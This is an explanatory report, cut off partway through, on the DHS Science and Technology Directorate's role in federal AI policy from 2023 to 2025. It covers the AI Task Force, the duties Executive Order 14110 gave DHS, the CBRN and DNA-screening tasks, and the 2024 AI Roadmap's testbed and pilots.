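# The DHS Science and Technology Directorate under Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 DHS AI Roadmap

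## What is the Science and Technology Directorate, and how did it come to help lead AI work at DHS?

The Science and Technology Directorate is the research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). From 2023 to early 2025, it helped lead the department's work on artificial intelligence (AI), first through an internal task force and later as the lead office for testing AI systems. Most of that work took place under Executive Order 14110 ("the order"), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The Directorate was one of several DHS offices involved, and accounts of the period often credit "DHS" with work that a single office did.

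### The Directorate and its head

The government created DHS after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by combining 22 agencies. By April 2023 it had 260,000 staff, according to a speech by Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023). Its operating agencies and offices, called components, do most of the work the public sees. Customs and Border Protection inspects travellers and goods at the border, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responds to disasters.

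Congress included the Directorate in the law that founded the department so that these agencies would have scientific advice and research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DHS S&T Directorate*, the Directorate runs several laboratories and funds research at other agencies, the Energy Department's national laboratories, universities and companies. It also oversees operational test and evaluation, which measures whether a system works as intended, and how it fails, before and during use. Its head, the Under Secretary for Science and Technology, is also the Secretary's science adviser.

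DHS's components set much of the Directorate's agenda. Dimitri Kusnezov, who led the Directorate throughout the Biden-era AI work, told Federal News Network that a component such as the Coast Guard lists its main worries, and the Directorate sorts out which of them technology could solve and which already have a solution on the market. The Directorate leaves small improvements to industry and looks for technologies that companies will eventually sustain by themselves.

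Kusnezov is a theoretical physicist who left academia for government around the time of the 2001 attacks. Before joining DHS, he was chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and a senior adviser to the Secretary of Energy, according to an HSToday profile. Defense Daily's *DHS Releases S&T Strategic Plan For Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* reported that the Directorate had issued its first strategic plan for AI and machine learning, a 24-page document, under Kathryn Coulter Mitchell, the acting head before Kusnezov. Although his office would spend much of 2024 working to a roadmap, Kusnezov told Federal News Network that he was "not a fan of strategic plans" because he saw no sense in fixing an end point while the world kept changing unpredictably.

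When Kusnezov discussed AI as a tool in public, he mostly asked questions. Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm* (2023) reports that at an industry event in the spring of 2023, he noted that TSA takes five million images a day and wondered whether foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data) would make a difference there. GovCon Wire's *DHS’ Dimitri Kusnezov Shares Vision for AI, Quantum & Other Tech Developments* reports that he also asked whether learning from so much data could reveal hidden patterns of risk at checkpoints and borders. His most concrete example was the work of DHS staff who look through images and video of child abuse and war atrocities to identify perpetrators and keep them out of the country. He wanted software to do more of that work.

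Kusnezov was more specific about AI as a threat. An attacker can mislead an AI system by altering the images or sounds it receives, without having to get code into it as in an ordinary cyberattack. "You don't even have to touch a system to subvert its intent," he told Federal News Network. He worried about water and power networks whose devices would exchange instructions through embedded code that no person ever reads. He had also mentioned deepfakes, meaning fabricated images, audio or video, at the spring event, and in an autumn talk covered by MeriTalk he gave examples of how they might be used. An immigration officer might not know whether the person in an interview was real. Someone could use a synthetic voice to call an emergency line, claim to be hiding from a school shooter, and answer the dispatcher's questions as they came. Kusnezov gave no figures on how often such things happened,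 and in the spring he had said that he was still trying to understand the subject.

### The AI Task Force

On 20 April 2023 Mayorkas signed a memorandum creating the department's first AI Task Force. He announced it the next day in his speech at the Council on Foreign Relations, together with a 90-day review of threats from China. FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security* sets out its terms. Mayorkas gave it four priorities:

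- in trade, to use AI to screen cargo, identify goods made with forced labour and protect supply chains;
- against fentanyl, to detect shipments better, intercept the chemicals from which traffickers make the drug, and target their networks;
- against online child sexual exploitation, to build AI into the forensic tools with which investigators find victims and perpetrators;
- in critical infrastructure, to work with government, industry and universities to assess how AI affects the ability to keep systems such as power and water secure.

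Three of these are plans to use AI, and only the last is mainly a study of its effects. Some early coverage was wrong about this. Government Executive's *The Homeland Security Department Announces Its First-Ever AI Task Force* (2023) described the group as focused solely on combating AI's negative repercussions, even though the article also listed the planned uses.

Kusnezov and Eric Hysen, the department's Chief Information Officer, became co-chairs. A Chief Information Officer runs an organisation's computer systems and oversees what it buys for them, so the co-chairs came from the office that researches and tests technology and the office that manages it. The task force had a one-year term, which Mayorkas could extend. It had to give him a concept of operations with milestones within 45 days and a progress report every 60 days after that. (Government Executive gave 60 days for the plan,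 probably by confusing the two deadlines.) The plan was therefore due in early June 2023, and three progress reports would have followed by the end of the year.

DHS does not appear to have published any of these documents. The evidence of what the task force did in its first year comes from officials' remarks and the policies that DHS credited to it. In June 2023 Hysen told a Senate subcommittee that the work was still at an early stage. That autumn Kusnezov said that the co-chairs had spent the first phase asking every component how far it had got with AI and where it wanted to go. He said they were now starting to identify the larger opportunities and would "report out early summer", meaning the summer of 2024, after the task force's original term had ended. There is little sign that a public report followed.

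The task force was also supposed to review and carry out recommendations from the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers whom Mayorkas had asked in March 2023 to study AI. That September, the council approved a report on using AI in critical missions (Bennet, 2023, *DHS Advisory Council Approves Recommendations on AI Use, Workforce Development, Grant Program*). It is unclear which recommendations the task force adopted. The department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties led a Responsible Use Group that assessed the risks that the task force's projects posed to individual rights.

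DHS components ran the systems behind the leading AI successes that the department advertised in the same months. *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (Hysen, 2023), written testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that Customs and Border Protection's models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. It also reports that Homeland Security Investigations, the department's criminal investigators, had used machine learning to enhance old images in an operation that identified 311 previously unknown victims of child sexual exploitation. Both examples closely match the task force's priorities, but Hysen attributed neither result to the task force or the Directorate. He did place one project under the task force's auspices, a set of trials of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) to help staff with research and first drafts, but said his own office would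 closely supervise it.

The task force continued past its first year. The department's fiscal year 2025 budget request included a $5 million change to support AI adoption, the order's requirements and the task force's charter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)*. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported that in January 2025 the department's Inspector General, its internal auditor, recommended that the task force evaluate and update the DHS AI strategy. The recommendation suggests that the task force was still operating then, and DHS seems never to have announced an end date.

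### Representative Mace's objection

Congress's first reactions were mixed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, welcomed the task force the day it was announced (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Statement on DHS Establishment of AI Task Force*, 2023). Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology, applauded the goal but raised two objections in a letter to Mayorkas of 15 May (House Oversight Committee, 2023).

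One complaint concerned the southern border. Mace wrote that more than 2.76 million people had crossed it illegally in fiscal year 2022, yet the memorandum did not contain "border security," "illegal immigration," or two similar terms she had looked for. She was right about the wording, but her case was weaker on substance. Screening cargo and intercepting fentanyl are largely border work, and the Washington Examiner's *Mayorkas deploys artificial intelligence to assist with border security* (2023) had presented the task force that way. Her complaint holds for migration, which none of the four priorities addressed.

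Mace also argued that the task force would further complicate an already fragmented federal approach. She wanted one policy for the whole government that would complement the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had written at Congress's direction. As evidence of fragmentation, she cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a report on AI risks that a Commerce Department agency planned to draft, and a pending order to restrict investment in Chinese technology. These examples give her argument little support, since only the Blueprint had much to do with how a department uses AI itself, and none of them obviously conflicts with a task force on fentanyl or cargo. The concern about too many bodies was more justified within DHS, which by the autumn had a task force, a Responsible Use Group, a separate AI Policy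 Working Group, a Chief AI Officer and two advisory subcommittees, all working on overlapping questions.

Mace asked for a staff briefing by 25 May. DHS does not appear to have replied publicly, and there is no public sign of whether the briefing took place. Hysen testified before Mace's subcommittee on 14 September 2023. The House Oversight Committee's transcript, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), shows that Mace, with a floor vote pending, used her five minutes to question the White House science adviser and did not ask Hysen about the task force or anything else.

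Hysen's testimony still addressed both of her points, though it didn't mention the letter. He began with an example from the San Ysidro border crossing in San Diego, where a Customs and Border Protection model flagged a car's crossing history in under 1.4 seconds and officers then found more than 75 kilograms of drugs in the car. He then cited the more than 200 autonomous surveillance towers that the Border Patrol had deployed along the southwest border. On coordination, he wrote that DHS was working to implement the Risk Management Framework and applied the Blueprint "as appropriate".

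### The first Chief AI Officer and the 2023 policies

Hysen began his spoken testimony that afternoon by announcing that Mayorkas had just named him the department's first Chief AI Officer. He would stay on as Chief Information Officer. In a press release that day, DHS said he would promote AI innovation and safety within the department and advise its leadership. DHS also announced two policies and credited the task force with developing both.

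Policy Statement 139-06 is a short set of principles for how components acquire and use AI. Components may adopt AI only where it is lawful and improves their work. They may not use it for indiscriminate or large-scale surveillance, or to make or support decisions based on improper consideration of race, religion, sex and similar traits. Mayorkas had signed the statement in August. According to Hysen's testimony, Congress had required such a policy in the 2023 defence authorisation act, so the task force was meeting a legal obligation and not only pursuing its own idea. The statement also set up the AI Policy Working Group, whose six officials included Hysen and Kusnezov, to work towards a permanent directive within 12 months.

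Directive 026-11 sets more detailed rules for face recognition. DHS must test every use of the technology for unintended bias. US citizens may opt out of certain uses unrelated to law enforcement, and officers may not use a match as the sole basis for enforcement action.

The directive is also the best evidence of how the two co-chairs' offices divided the work. According to HSToday, the Chief Information Officer oversaw the buying, management and use of face recognition and approved each use together with the head of the component concerned. Kusnezov was to provide scientific and engineering support, define measures of accuracy and performance, and develop the test procedures. DHS named the privacy office, the civil rights office and the Chief Information Officer's own office as reviewers of new uses, but not the Directorate. In an emergency, the Chief Information Officer could give a component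 provisional approval for 30 days, with notice to the policy, privacy and civil rights offices but, again, not the Directorate.

Giving the Chief AI Officer post to Hysen extended the same division to AI in general. DHS never explained publicly why it chose the Chief Information Officer over the head of the Directorate, beyond Mayorkas's praise for Hysen's leadership and experience. Hysen's view of AI suggests a reason. He told Congress that DHS sought to govern AI as an extension of how it managed information technology, and he cited three federal laws that already shaped his authority over IT. In an interview for Federal News Network's *DHS to lean further into AI with generative pilots* (2023), he predicted that close to 100 per cent of the department's systems would come to use AI. On that view, AI needs no separate chain of command, because the official who approves the software will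 also be approving the AI in it.

The Directorate therefore had influence but not the final say. It could show that a face-matching algorithm performed badly for some group of travellers, but Hysen and the component decided whether to stop using it. Kusnezov remained co-chair of the task force, science adviser to Mayorkas and a member of the working group. The new post covered only AI inside the department. Kusnezov had talked most about hostile uses of AI, and responsibility for these remained divided among the task force, the Directorate and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the component for cyber defence.

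Hysen alone signed the next policy, a memorandum, on 24 October 2023. FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance* reported that it encouraged staff to use approved commercial tools such as ChatGPT for drafting and research, but only with open-source information. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six days after the memorandum. Draft White House guidance for carrying out the order called for a Chief AI Officer at every federal agency, and DHS already had one in the office that ran its computers.

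## What did Executive Order 14110 ask of DHS, and how much of it fell to the Directorate?

Executive Order 14110 applied to the whole federal government and covered subjects from biological weapons to hiring and housing. Three of its 13 sections (safety and security, innovation, and American leadership abroad) gave lead tasks to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The order assigned none of these tasks to the Directorate by name (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

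### The offices the order named

The order never mentions the Directorate or its head. The words "science and technology" appear in the names of other bodies, such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Defense Department's Science and Technology Reinvention Laboratories.

The order does name three other parts of DHS. CISA's director had to help other agencies assess AI risks that cut across infrastructure sectors, and CISA was to help draft government-wide advice on external testing of AI. The order gave the work on AI-related theft of intellectual property to the director of the National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center, and listed Customs and Border Protection among the agencies with which that centre should share information.

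Elsewhere the order assigned tasks to the Secretary and let him choose which office would carry them out. By contrast, it repeatedly directed the Secretary of Commerce to act through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mayorkas could therefore have passed most of the DHS tasks to the Directorate, but the order's text alone cannot show whether he did. The order also provided no money and made every task subject to available funds.

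The Directorate's omission is most surprising in testing, its own speciality. The order gave AI model evaluation tools and testbeds to the Energy Department, which had 270 days to plan tools for detecting whether a model's output might pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or other threats. NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and DHS had only a coordinating role. The federated AI testbed that the Directorate took on in 2024 came from DHS's own roadmap.

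### The main tasks and what came of them

Most of the deadlines ran from the order's signing on 30 October 2023, but the one for the screening stress tests ran from the publication of a separate White House framework.

| Task | Section | Deadline | Responsible office | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure | 4.3(a)(iii) | 180 days (27 April 2024) | Secretary, working with CISA | DHS published them on 29 April 2024 |
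| AI Safety and Security Board | 4.3(a)(v) | None | Secretary | Members named in April 2024; memberships ended in January 2025 |
| Pilot on finding software vulnerabilities with AI | 4.3(b) | 180 days, with a report at 270 (26 July 2024) | Secretary; CISA ran it | CISA judged AI a useful supplement to existing tools |
| Evaluation of AI and CBRN threats | 4.4(a)(i) | 180 days (27 April 2024) | Secretary; CWMD wrote the report | Sent to the President in April 2024, public in June |
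| Stress tests of nucleic acid synthesis screening | 4.4(b)(iv) | 180 days after the screening framework (26 October 2024) | Secretary; no lead office publicly identified | No framework for the tests appears to be public |
| Immigration routes for AI experts | 5.1 | 90 to 180 days, by task | Secretary, partly with the State Department; US Citizenship and Immigration Services | Final rule on H-1B visas in December 2024 |
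| AI-related intellectual property theft | 5.2(d) | 180 days (27 April 2024) | National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center | The White House counted it as done in April 2024 |
| International work on infrastructure | 11(d) | Plan in 270 days (26 July 2024), report 180 days later | Secretary, with the State Department | The White House counted the plan as done in July 2024 |

The infrastructure guidelines were the broadest of these tasks. They applied the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage) to the owners and operators of systems such as power and water. Compliance was voluntary, but the order gave the President's national security adviser and budget director 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate steps towards making all or part of them mandatory. That period ended in late December 2024, less than a month before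 Trump revoked the order.

Mayorkas appointed 22 people to the board, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, to advise him and infrastructure operators on the safe use of AI. In November 2024 DHS published a framework, developed with the board, that proposed voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. In January 2025, less than a year after the board was formed, the department's new leadership ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees, including the board's.

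CISA's pilot had the narrower purpose of finding flaws in government systems other than national security systems, which the order left to the Defense Department. CISA compared products that used AI, including large language models, with products that did not. In July 2024 it concluded that AI worked best alongside existing tools and could not yet replace them. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new tool that was little better than the old one. CISA tested products from early 2024, and AI has since become much better at such work.

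The immigration tasks fell to US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS component that decides visa petitions. It had to clarify the immigration routes for people of "extraordinary ability" and startup founders, publish a guide for AI experts, and report on how such experts had used the immigration system. The order also required DHS to continue modernising the H-1B visa, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. DHS had proposed the rule changes a week before Biden signed the order, so the final version was only partly due to the order.

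The evidence is thinner for the last two tasks in the table. The intellectual property centre had to assign staff to collect reports of AI-related theft, investigate those that affected national security, and advise companies on protecting themselves. The international plan was meant to persuade other countries to adopt the infrastructure guidelines. The White House announced in April 2024 that agencies had completed every 180-day action on schedule, and in July it said the same of the 270-day actions. These blanket statements cover both tasks but don't describe the quality of the work. If DHS finished the international plan on its due date, the required follow-up report was due on 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation.

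Other DHS offices led or shared at least five of the eight tasks. The Directorate could most plausibly have contributed to the two on biological and chemical threats, because it already ran laboratories in both fields: the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center and the Chemical Security Analysis Center.

### The report on AI and weapons of mass destruction

Section 4.4(a)(i) gave the Secretary 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to consider how AI could help counter such threats. The order called for particular attention to biological weapons. DHS had to consult the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and independent evaluators, then send the President a report that identified which types of model might be dangerous and recommended how to regulate or oversee their training,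 release and use.

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) wrote the report, which MeriTalk said was 24 pages long and completed in late April 2024. On 29 April, DHS released only a fact sheet, together with the infrastructure guidelines. The full report became public almost two months later, on 21 June according to MeriTalk or 24 June according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024), an early article, credited both CISA and CWMD with the analysis, but later coverage credited CWMD alone.

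Despite its title, the report dealt mainly with chemical and biological threats. In FedScoop's *DHS official: AI could exacerbate chemical and biological threats*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who headed CWMD, explained that a great deal of chemical and biological information is on the open internet, where AI models can absorb it, while nuclear research tends to be on closed or classified networks. The Energy Department was also preparing its own classified report on nuclear threats, so CWMD left that subject to it.

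CWMD concluded that AI could make it easier for malicious people to plan chemical and biological attacks. It also thought that weaknesses in US safety rules and their enforcement, combined with wider use of AI, made dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or accidental. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) noted that an attacker still needed access to a laboratory. CWMD thought that remotely operated "cloud labs" might weaken this barrier.

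Some of the report's findings were less alarming. According to Axios's *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*, CWMD found that some chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates and produced false information, though it expected their accuracy to improve. It also saw uses for AI in spotting signs of an attack, tracing an attack to its source and checking compliance with weapons treaties. Callahan estimated that AI was three to five years from being able to help turn a dangerous digital design into a physical product, and she expected that step to remain hard.

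Most of the recommendations concerned access to information and the testing of models. As FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* and Nextgov reported, CWMD wanted the government and its partners to:

- agree criteria for keeping the most sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases on which AI could train;
- make providers of high-risk tools and services check who their customers are;
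- support more selective ways of releasing source code and model weights, the numerical settings that determine how a model behaves;
- create a standard framework for outside experts to test models before release, and for developers to report hazards afterwards;
- set thresholds for answers from language models that are too dangerous to allow.

FedScoop noted that it was unclear what the last of these would involve. The order had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing models, and the answer was cautious. None of the recommendations had legal force. Callahan argued that rules on AI tended to address "yesterday's problem" and preferred to start with existing law, such as export controls and intellectual property rights, rather than new regulation.

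Callahan also sounded more optimistic about the existing rules than her office's report did. The report identified the lack of an overall legal framework for AI research as one of the main challenges, and it warned that the division of responsibility among agencies could obstruct information sharing. Callahan said she had become "more sanguine" as she studied the matter, because several agencies with different powers could attack a problem from several directions. Her argument works only if the agencies coordinate, which the report described as difficult. CWMD planned next to pursue the recommendations through existing government coordination groups and to add AI to its own threat assessments.

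None of this coverage mentions the Directorate. Callahan said her office had spoken to all the major AI developers and to many academic organisations and think tanks, and FedScoop added the Energy Department and model evaluators to the list. She described no experiments by CWMD on the models themselves. If the report did rest on consultation, CWMD had little need for the Directorate's laboratories and testing. The Directorate's scientists may have advised CWMD informally, but there is no public evidence that they did.

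### The stress tests of DNA screening

The second biological task was closer to the Directorate's usual work. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA and RNA from companies, and a malicious customer could try to order part of a dangerous pathogen. The industry guards against this through nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which a company compares each order with known sequences of concern and, if it finds a match, checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the material. American companies had screened orders voluntarily since the 2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

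The order divided the work of strengthening this defence among several agencies. OSTP had to write a screening framework, agencies that funded life-sciences research had to make their grantees buy only from companies that followed it, and NIST had to develop technical standards with the industry. DHS had to test whether the screening worked. Within 180 days of the framework's publication, the Secretary had to develop a way "to conduct structured evaluation and stress testing" of screening, including the systems that companies used. He then had to report the results to the White House each year, with any recommendations for improvement.

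OSTP (2024) published its framework on 29 April, which made the DHS deadline 26 October 2024. To comply, a company had to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect its data, and issue a statement that it was doing so. OSTP did not require an outside inspector to confirm the statement. *Recommendations to OTSP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argued that relying on companies' own word had "permitted dangerous gaps".

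Even honest companies could not be sure that their statements were accurate. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), which ran a series of workshops for NIST in 2024, reported that companies had no way to measure how well their screening performed (EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025)). NIST built a set of test sequences so that a company could run its software on them and have an independent third party confirm that it flagged the right ones. The test set cannot show whether staff would notice a false identity or accept a flimsy explanation for an order, but a stress test could, because it examines the whole process from the customer's first contact to the company's decision.

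EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a private project to run such a test in 2024 and 2025, with funding from Sentinel Bio. A team would submit orders to companies through their normal sales channels, using customers and sequences that posed different levels of risk. EBRC would then record how the companies responded and brief interested parties on the weaknesses, without naming the companies. EBRC described the project as "entirely independent" of any work by DHS under the order.

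DHS does not appear to have published its own stress-testing framework. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists US policy actions on screening from 2006 to February 2026, and the only DHS document it includes is the March 2024 roadmap, which predates the screening framework. On the order's first anniversary, four days after the DHS deadline, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due in the first year. DHS may therefore have finished a framework and kept it private, possibly because a detailed account of how the government tests screening could help people evade it. But the announcement covered more than 100 actions, so it is weak evidence that any one of them was completed.

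It is also unclear which DHS office had the job. The order named only the Secretary, and Epstein and colleagues refer only to DHS as a whole. CWMD was an obvious candidate because it had written the CBRN report, and so was the Directorate because it had a biodefence laboratory and testing staff. The membership of the planning committee for EBRC's workshops does not help identify the office, since it included officials from NIST and the Department of Health and Human Services but nobody from DHS. Without better evidence, the Directorate should not be credited with this task or blamed for its lack of visible results.

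Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to DHS and left the screening framework in doubt. The requirement for federally funded researchers had already been delayed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) had announced that the requirement would start on 26 October 2024, but *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned start of its first stage as 26 April 2025. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He wanted stronger enforcement and wanted screening to cover research without federal funding as well.

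Accounts differ on how the May order affected the existing framework. Epstein and colleagues write that it "countermanded" the funding requirements, while a notice on ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* mentions only that agencies will revise or replace the framework. The 90 days ended on 3 August 2025, but Mehta and Hopkins report that the new version was still pending in March 2026, which left companies and researchers waiting.

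Interest in stress testing continued after the DHS task ended. In July 2025 ARI asked OSTP to include independent audits and stress tests of both customer and sequence checks in the new framework. NIST continued its own work under the new administration and began monthly screening tests in August 2025. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced what Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies, with a mechanism to enforce it.

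## What did the 2024 AI Roadmap give the Directorate to do, and what did the three pilots show?

Mayorkas and Hysen announced DHS's Artificial Intelligence Roadmap ("the roadmap") on 18 March 2024, less than five months after Biden signed the order. The order left out the Directorate, but the roadmap explicitly put it in charge of testing AI for the department. Other offices ran the three generative AI pilots that attracted most of the press coverage.

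### Which office held which task

The roadmap divided the year's work into three lines of effort, which AFCEA's *DHS Releases AI Roadmap for 2024* lists as using AI responsibly in the department's own missions, promoting AI safety and security nationwide, and building partnerships. The first two assigned specific jobs to named offices. The third was mostly an intention to share knowledge with companies, universities and other governments, and coverage of the roadmap names no office in charge of it.

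AFCEA, Federal News Network (2024) and Passenger Terminal Today between them report these main tasks:

| Office | Tasks in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| The Directorate | A working group on testing AI, an Action Plan, and the federated AI testbed |
| Chief Information Officer | The AI sandbox and the HackDHS exercise |
| Homeland Security Investigations | A pilot on case reports, and help for AI developers against theft of intellectual property |
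| FEMA | A pilot on hazard mitigation plans |
| US Citizenship and Immigration Services | A pilot on training officers |
| Customs and Border Protection | More X-ray and similar scanning at the border, using the resulting data to spot anomalies better |
| CISA | AI security guidance, advice on infrastructure risks, and the vulnerability pilot |
| CWMD | The CBRN report |

The sandbox and the three generative AI pilots, like the testbed, were the department's own additions to what the order had asked for.

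Hysen's sandbox was separate from the Directorate's testbed. It would let a first group of staff experiment with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in their own systems. Hysen's office aimed to admit more users within a year. Federal News Network suggested that the sandbox might let components explore more sensitive work than Hysen's 2023 memorandum on commercial chatbots allowed. Biometric Update's *DHS maps its goals and next actions for safe AI* reported that privacy and civil rights officials would help create the sandbox. It was eventually to include testing standards suited to DHS's missions. The Directorate's working group would have been a natural source for these standards, though none of the coverage connects the two.

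In the HackDHS exercise, the chief information security officer was to use vetted researchers to look for security flaws in the department's computer systems. It is unclear how much of this concerned AI. Federal News Network described a search for "AI-driven vulnerabilities", while AFCEA described one for weaknesses in DHS's IT systems generally. News reports on DHS's October 2024 progress update mention neither the exercise nor the sandbox. By August 2025 the department had an internal chatbot called DHSChat, according to GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* (2025), but it is unclear whether DHSChat was developed from the sandbox.

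### The Directorate's testing assignment

The Directorate had to convene a working group on the test and evaluation of AI and machine learning. The group would support DHS systems and publish an Action Plan, which Passenger Terminal Today reports was to cover five subjects:

- pilots and use cases;
- the data used to train and test algorithms;
- the acquisition of systems that contain AI;
- the use of AI as a testing tool;
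- adversaries who use AI.

The plan would therefore have covered a system from its training data to its purchase and use. Acquisition may have mattered most in practice, because a component has more influence over a supplier before signing a contract than afterwards. The last subject was close to Kusnezov's concern with hostile uses of AI.

The Directorate also had to build the federated AI testbed, which would provide independent assessments to DHS components and "homeland security enterprise operators". That term normally includes state and local agencies and private companies that share the department's work. The first stage consisted of an initial use case, a basic testing capability and a five-year execution plan. Biometric Update reported a five-year deadline, but in the wording quoted by Federal News Network, five years is the length of the plan and there is no completion date. Accounts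 of the roadmap don't identify the first use case or the testbed's budget.

They don't define "federated" either. In computing, the word usually means that separate organisations keep control of their own systems and data while following common rules. The alternative would be for every component to send its systems to a central laboratory for testing.

The pilot at Homeland Security Investigations, in which an LLM searched and summarised case reports, shows why a federated design might make sense. Such reports can identify victims, suspects and informants, so investigators would have good reason not to copy them to another office's laboratory. In a federated test, the reports could stay on the investigators' computers, and only the test scores would need to leave. The Directorate would supply the method, including how to choose the sample and what to count as an error. Investigators would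 mark the important facts in some closed cases, and testers would count how many of those facts the LLM's summaries left out or got wrong, and how many details it invented. To test the search function, they would check how many of the relevant reports it found and how many irrelevant ones it returned. If other components used the same definitions, DHS could compare their systems.

An independent assessment would need testers who had not built the tool and did not want to use it. They would have to choose cases the developers had not seen, since a developer can tune a system to do well on familiar examples. They would also have to be able to report a bad result to someone above the component. The Directorate was reasonably well placed for this, because it did not run investigations and its head advised the Secretary directly. But in a federated test, the testers would still depend on the component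 for access and honest data. In the accounts of the roadmap, the Directorate also had no power to stop a component from using a system that had failed.

Development and evaluation seem to have been less separate in this pilot. DHS said that its new AI Corps had helped create the investigators' tool, and in the same statement credited the corps with "extensive evaluations" of priority projects (Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024)). If those evaluations included this tool, the corps was evaluating a tool it had helped create.

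### Did the working group meet or the testbed open?

The working group does not appear to have published an Action Plan, a list of members or a record of any meeting. DHS does not appear to have announced the testbed's opening or released an assessment from it.

Later accounts of the department's AI work tend to leave out the testbed and the Action Plan. For example, in August 2025 GovWin IQ, which analyses government spending for contractors, listed what DHS had done since publishing the roadmap. The list included the completed pilots, AI Corps recruitment, DHSChat and several guidance documents, but not the testbed or the plan.

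The best evidence that some of the work continued is a small item in the Directorate's fiscal year 2026 budget. GovWin IQ reports $180,000 for an AI specialist within the Directorate's "AI Testing and Evaluation" activities, to improve AI governance across DHS. The Directorate still had a budget category for testing AI more than a year after the roadmap. The $180,000 may be only part of its spending on such work, and it does not show that the testbed existed. In early 2026, HSToday's *Science and Technology Directorate Shares 2025 Year in Review* (2026) introduced the Directorate's account of its year with its work on border security.

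This silence is weaker evidence about the working group than about the testbed, because internal committees often meet without telling the public. A testing service for outside operators as well as components would need to tell potential customers that it was open, though it might keep its results private.

### The investigators' search tool

DHS components ran all three generative AI pilots. FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* reported that the pilots had about $5 million in total, and that DHS was working with Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and using cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It is not clear how DHS divided the money or which company's model each pilot used.

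Homeland Security Investigations wanted its staff to find information in case reports more quickly, such as whether a name or a smuggling method in one report also appeared in others. OODA Loop's *Dept of Homeland Security Embraces AI* (2024) says the LLM would summarise reports and search them for information relevant to the context. PYMNTS's *Department of Homeland Security First Gov’t Agency to Embrace AI* reported that the investigators would test AI on detecting fentanyl and fighting child sexual exploitation. The tool might help in such cases, but it worked on documents and did not detect drugs.

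The investigators used open-source models, which an organisation can download and run on its own computers. This is useful for sensitive material. Biometric Update's *DHS unveils ‘playbook’ for deployment of AI by the public sector* reports that DHS later recommended considering similar models for offline law enforcement work. Meta was the only one of the three AI companies then releasing its main language models this way, so it is the most likely supplier, but DHS does not seem to have confirmed that.

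In October 2024 DHS reported that open-source models had given the investigators enough flexibility to experiment and measure effectiveness. That finding is about the choice of model, not how effective the tool was or whether it missed important reports. Homeland Security Investigations planned to keep testing and improving open-source models, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. There is no clear public evidence that this tool went into regular use.

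### FEMA's planning assistant

To receive certain FEMA grants, local governments need an approved hazard mitigation plan, which sets out local risks from disasters such as floods and how to reduce them. Two of these grant programmes allocated more than $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*. Writing a plan can be a burden, particularly for local governments with few staff, and the pilot was meant to include underserved communities.

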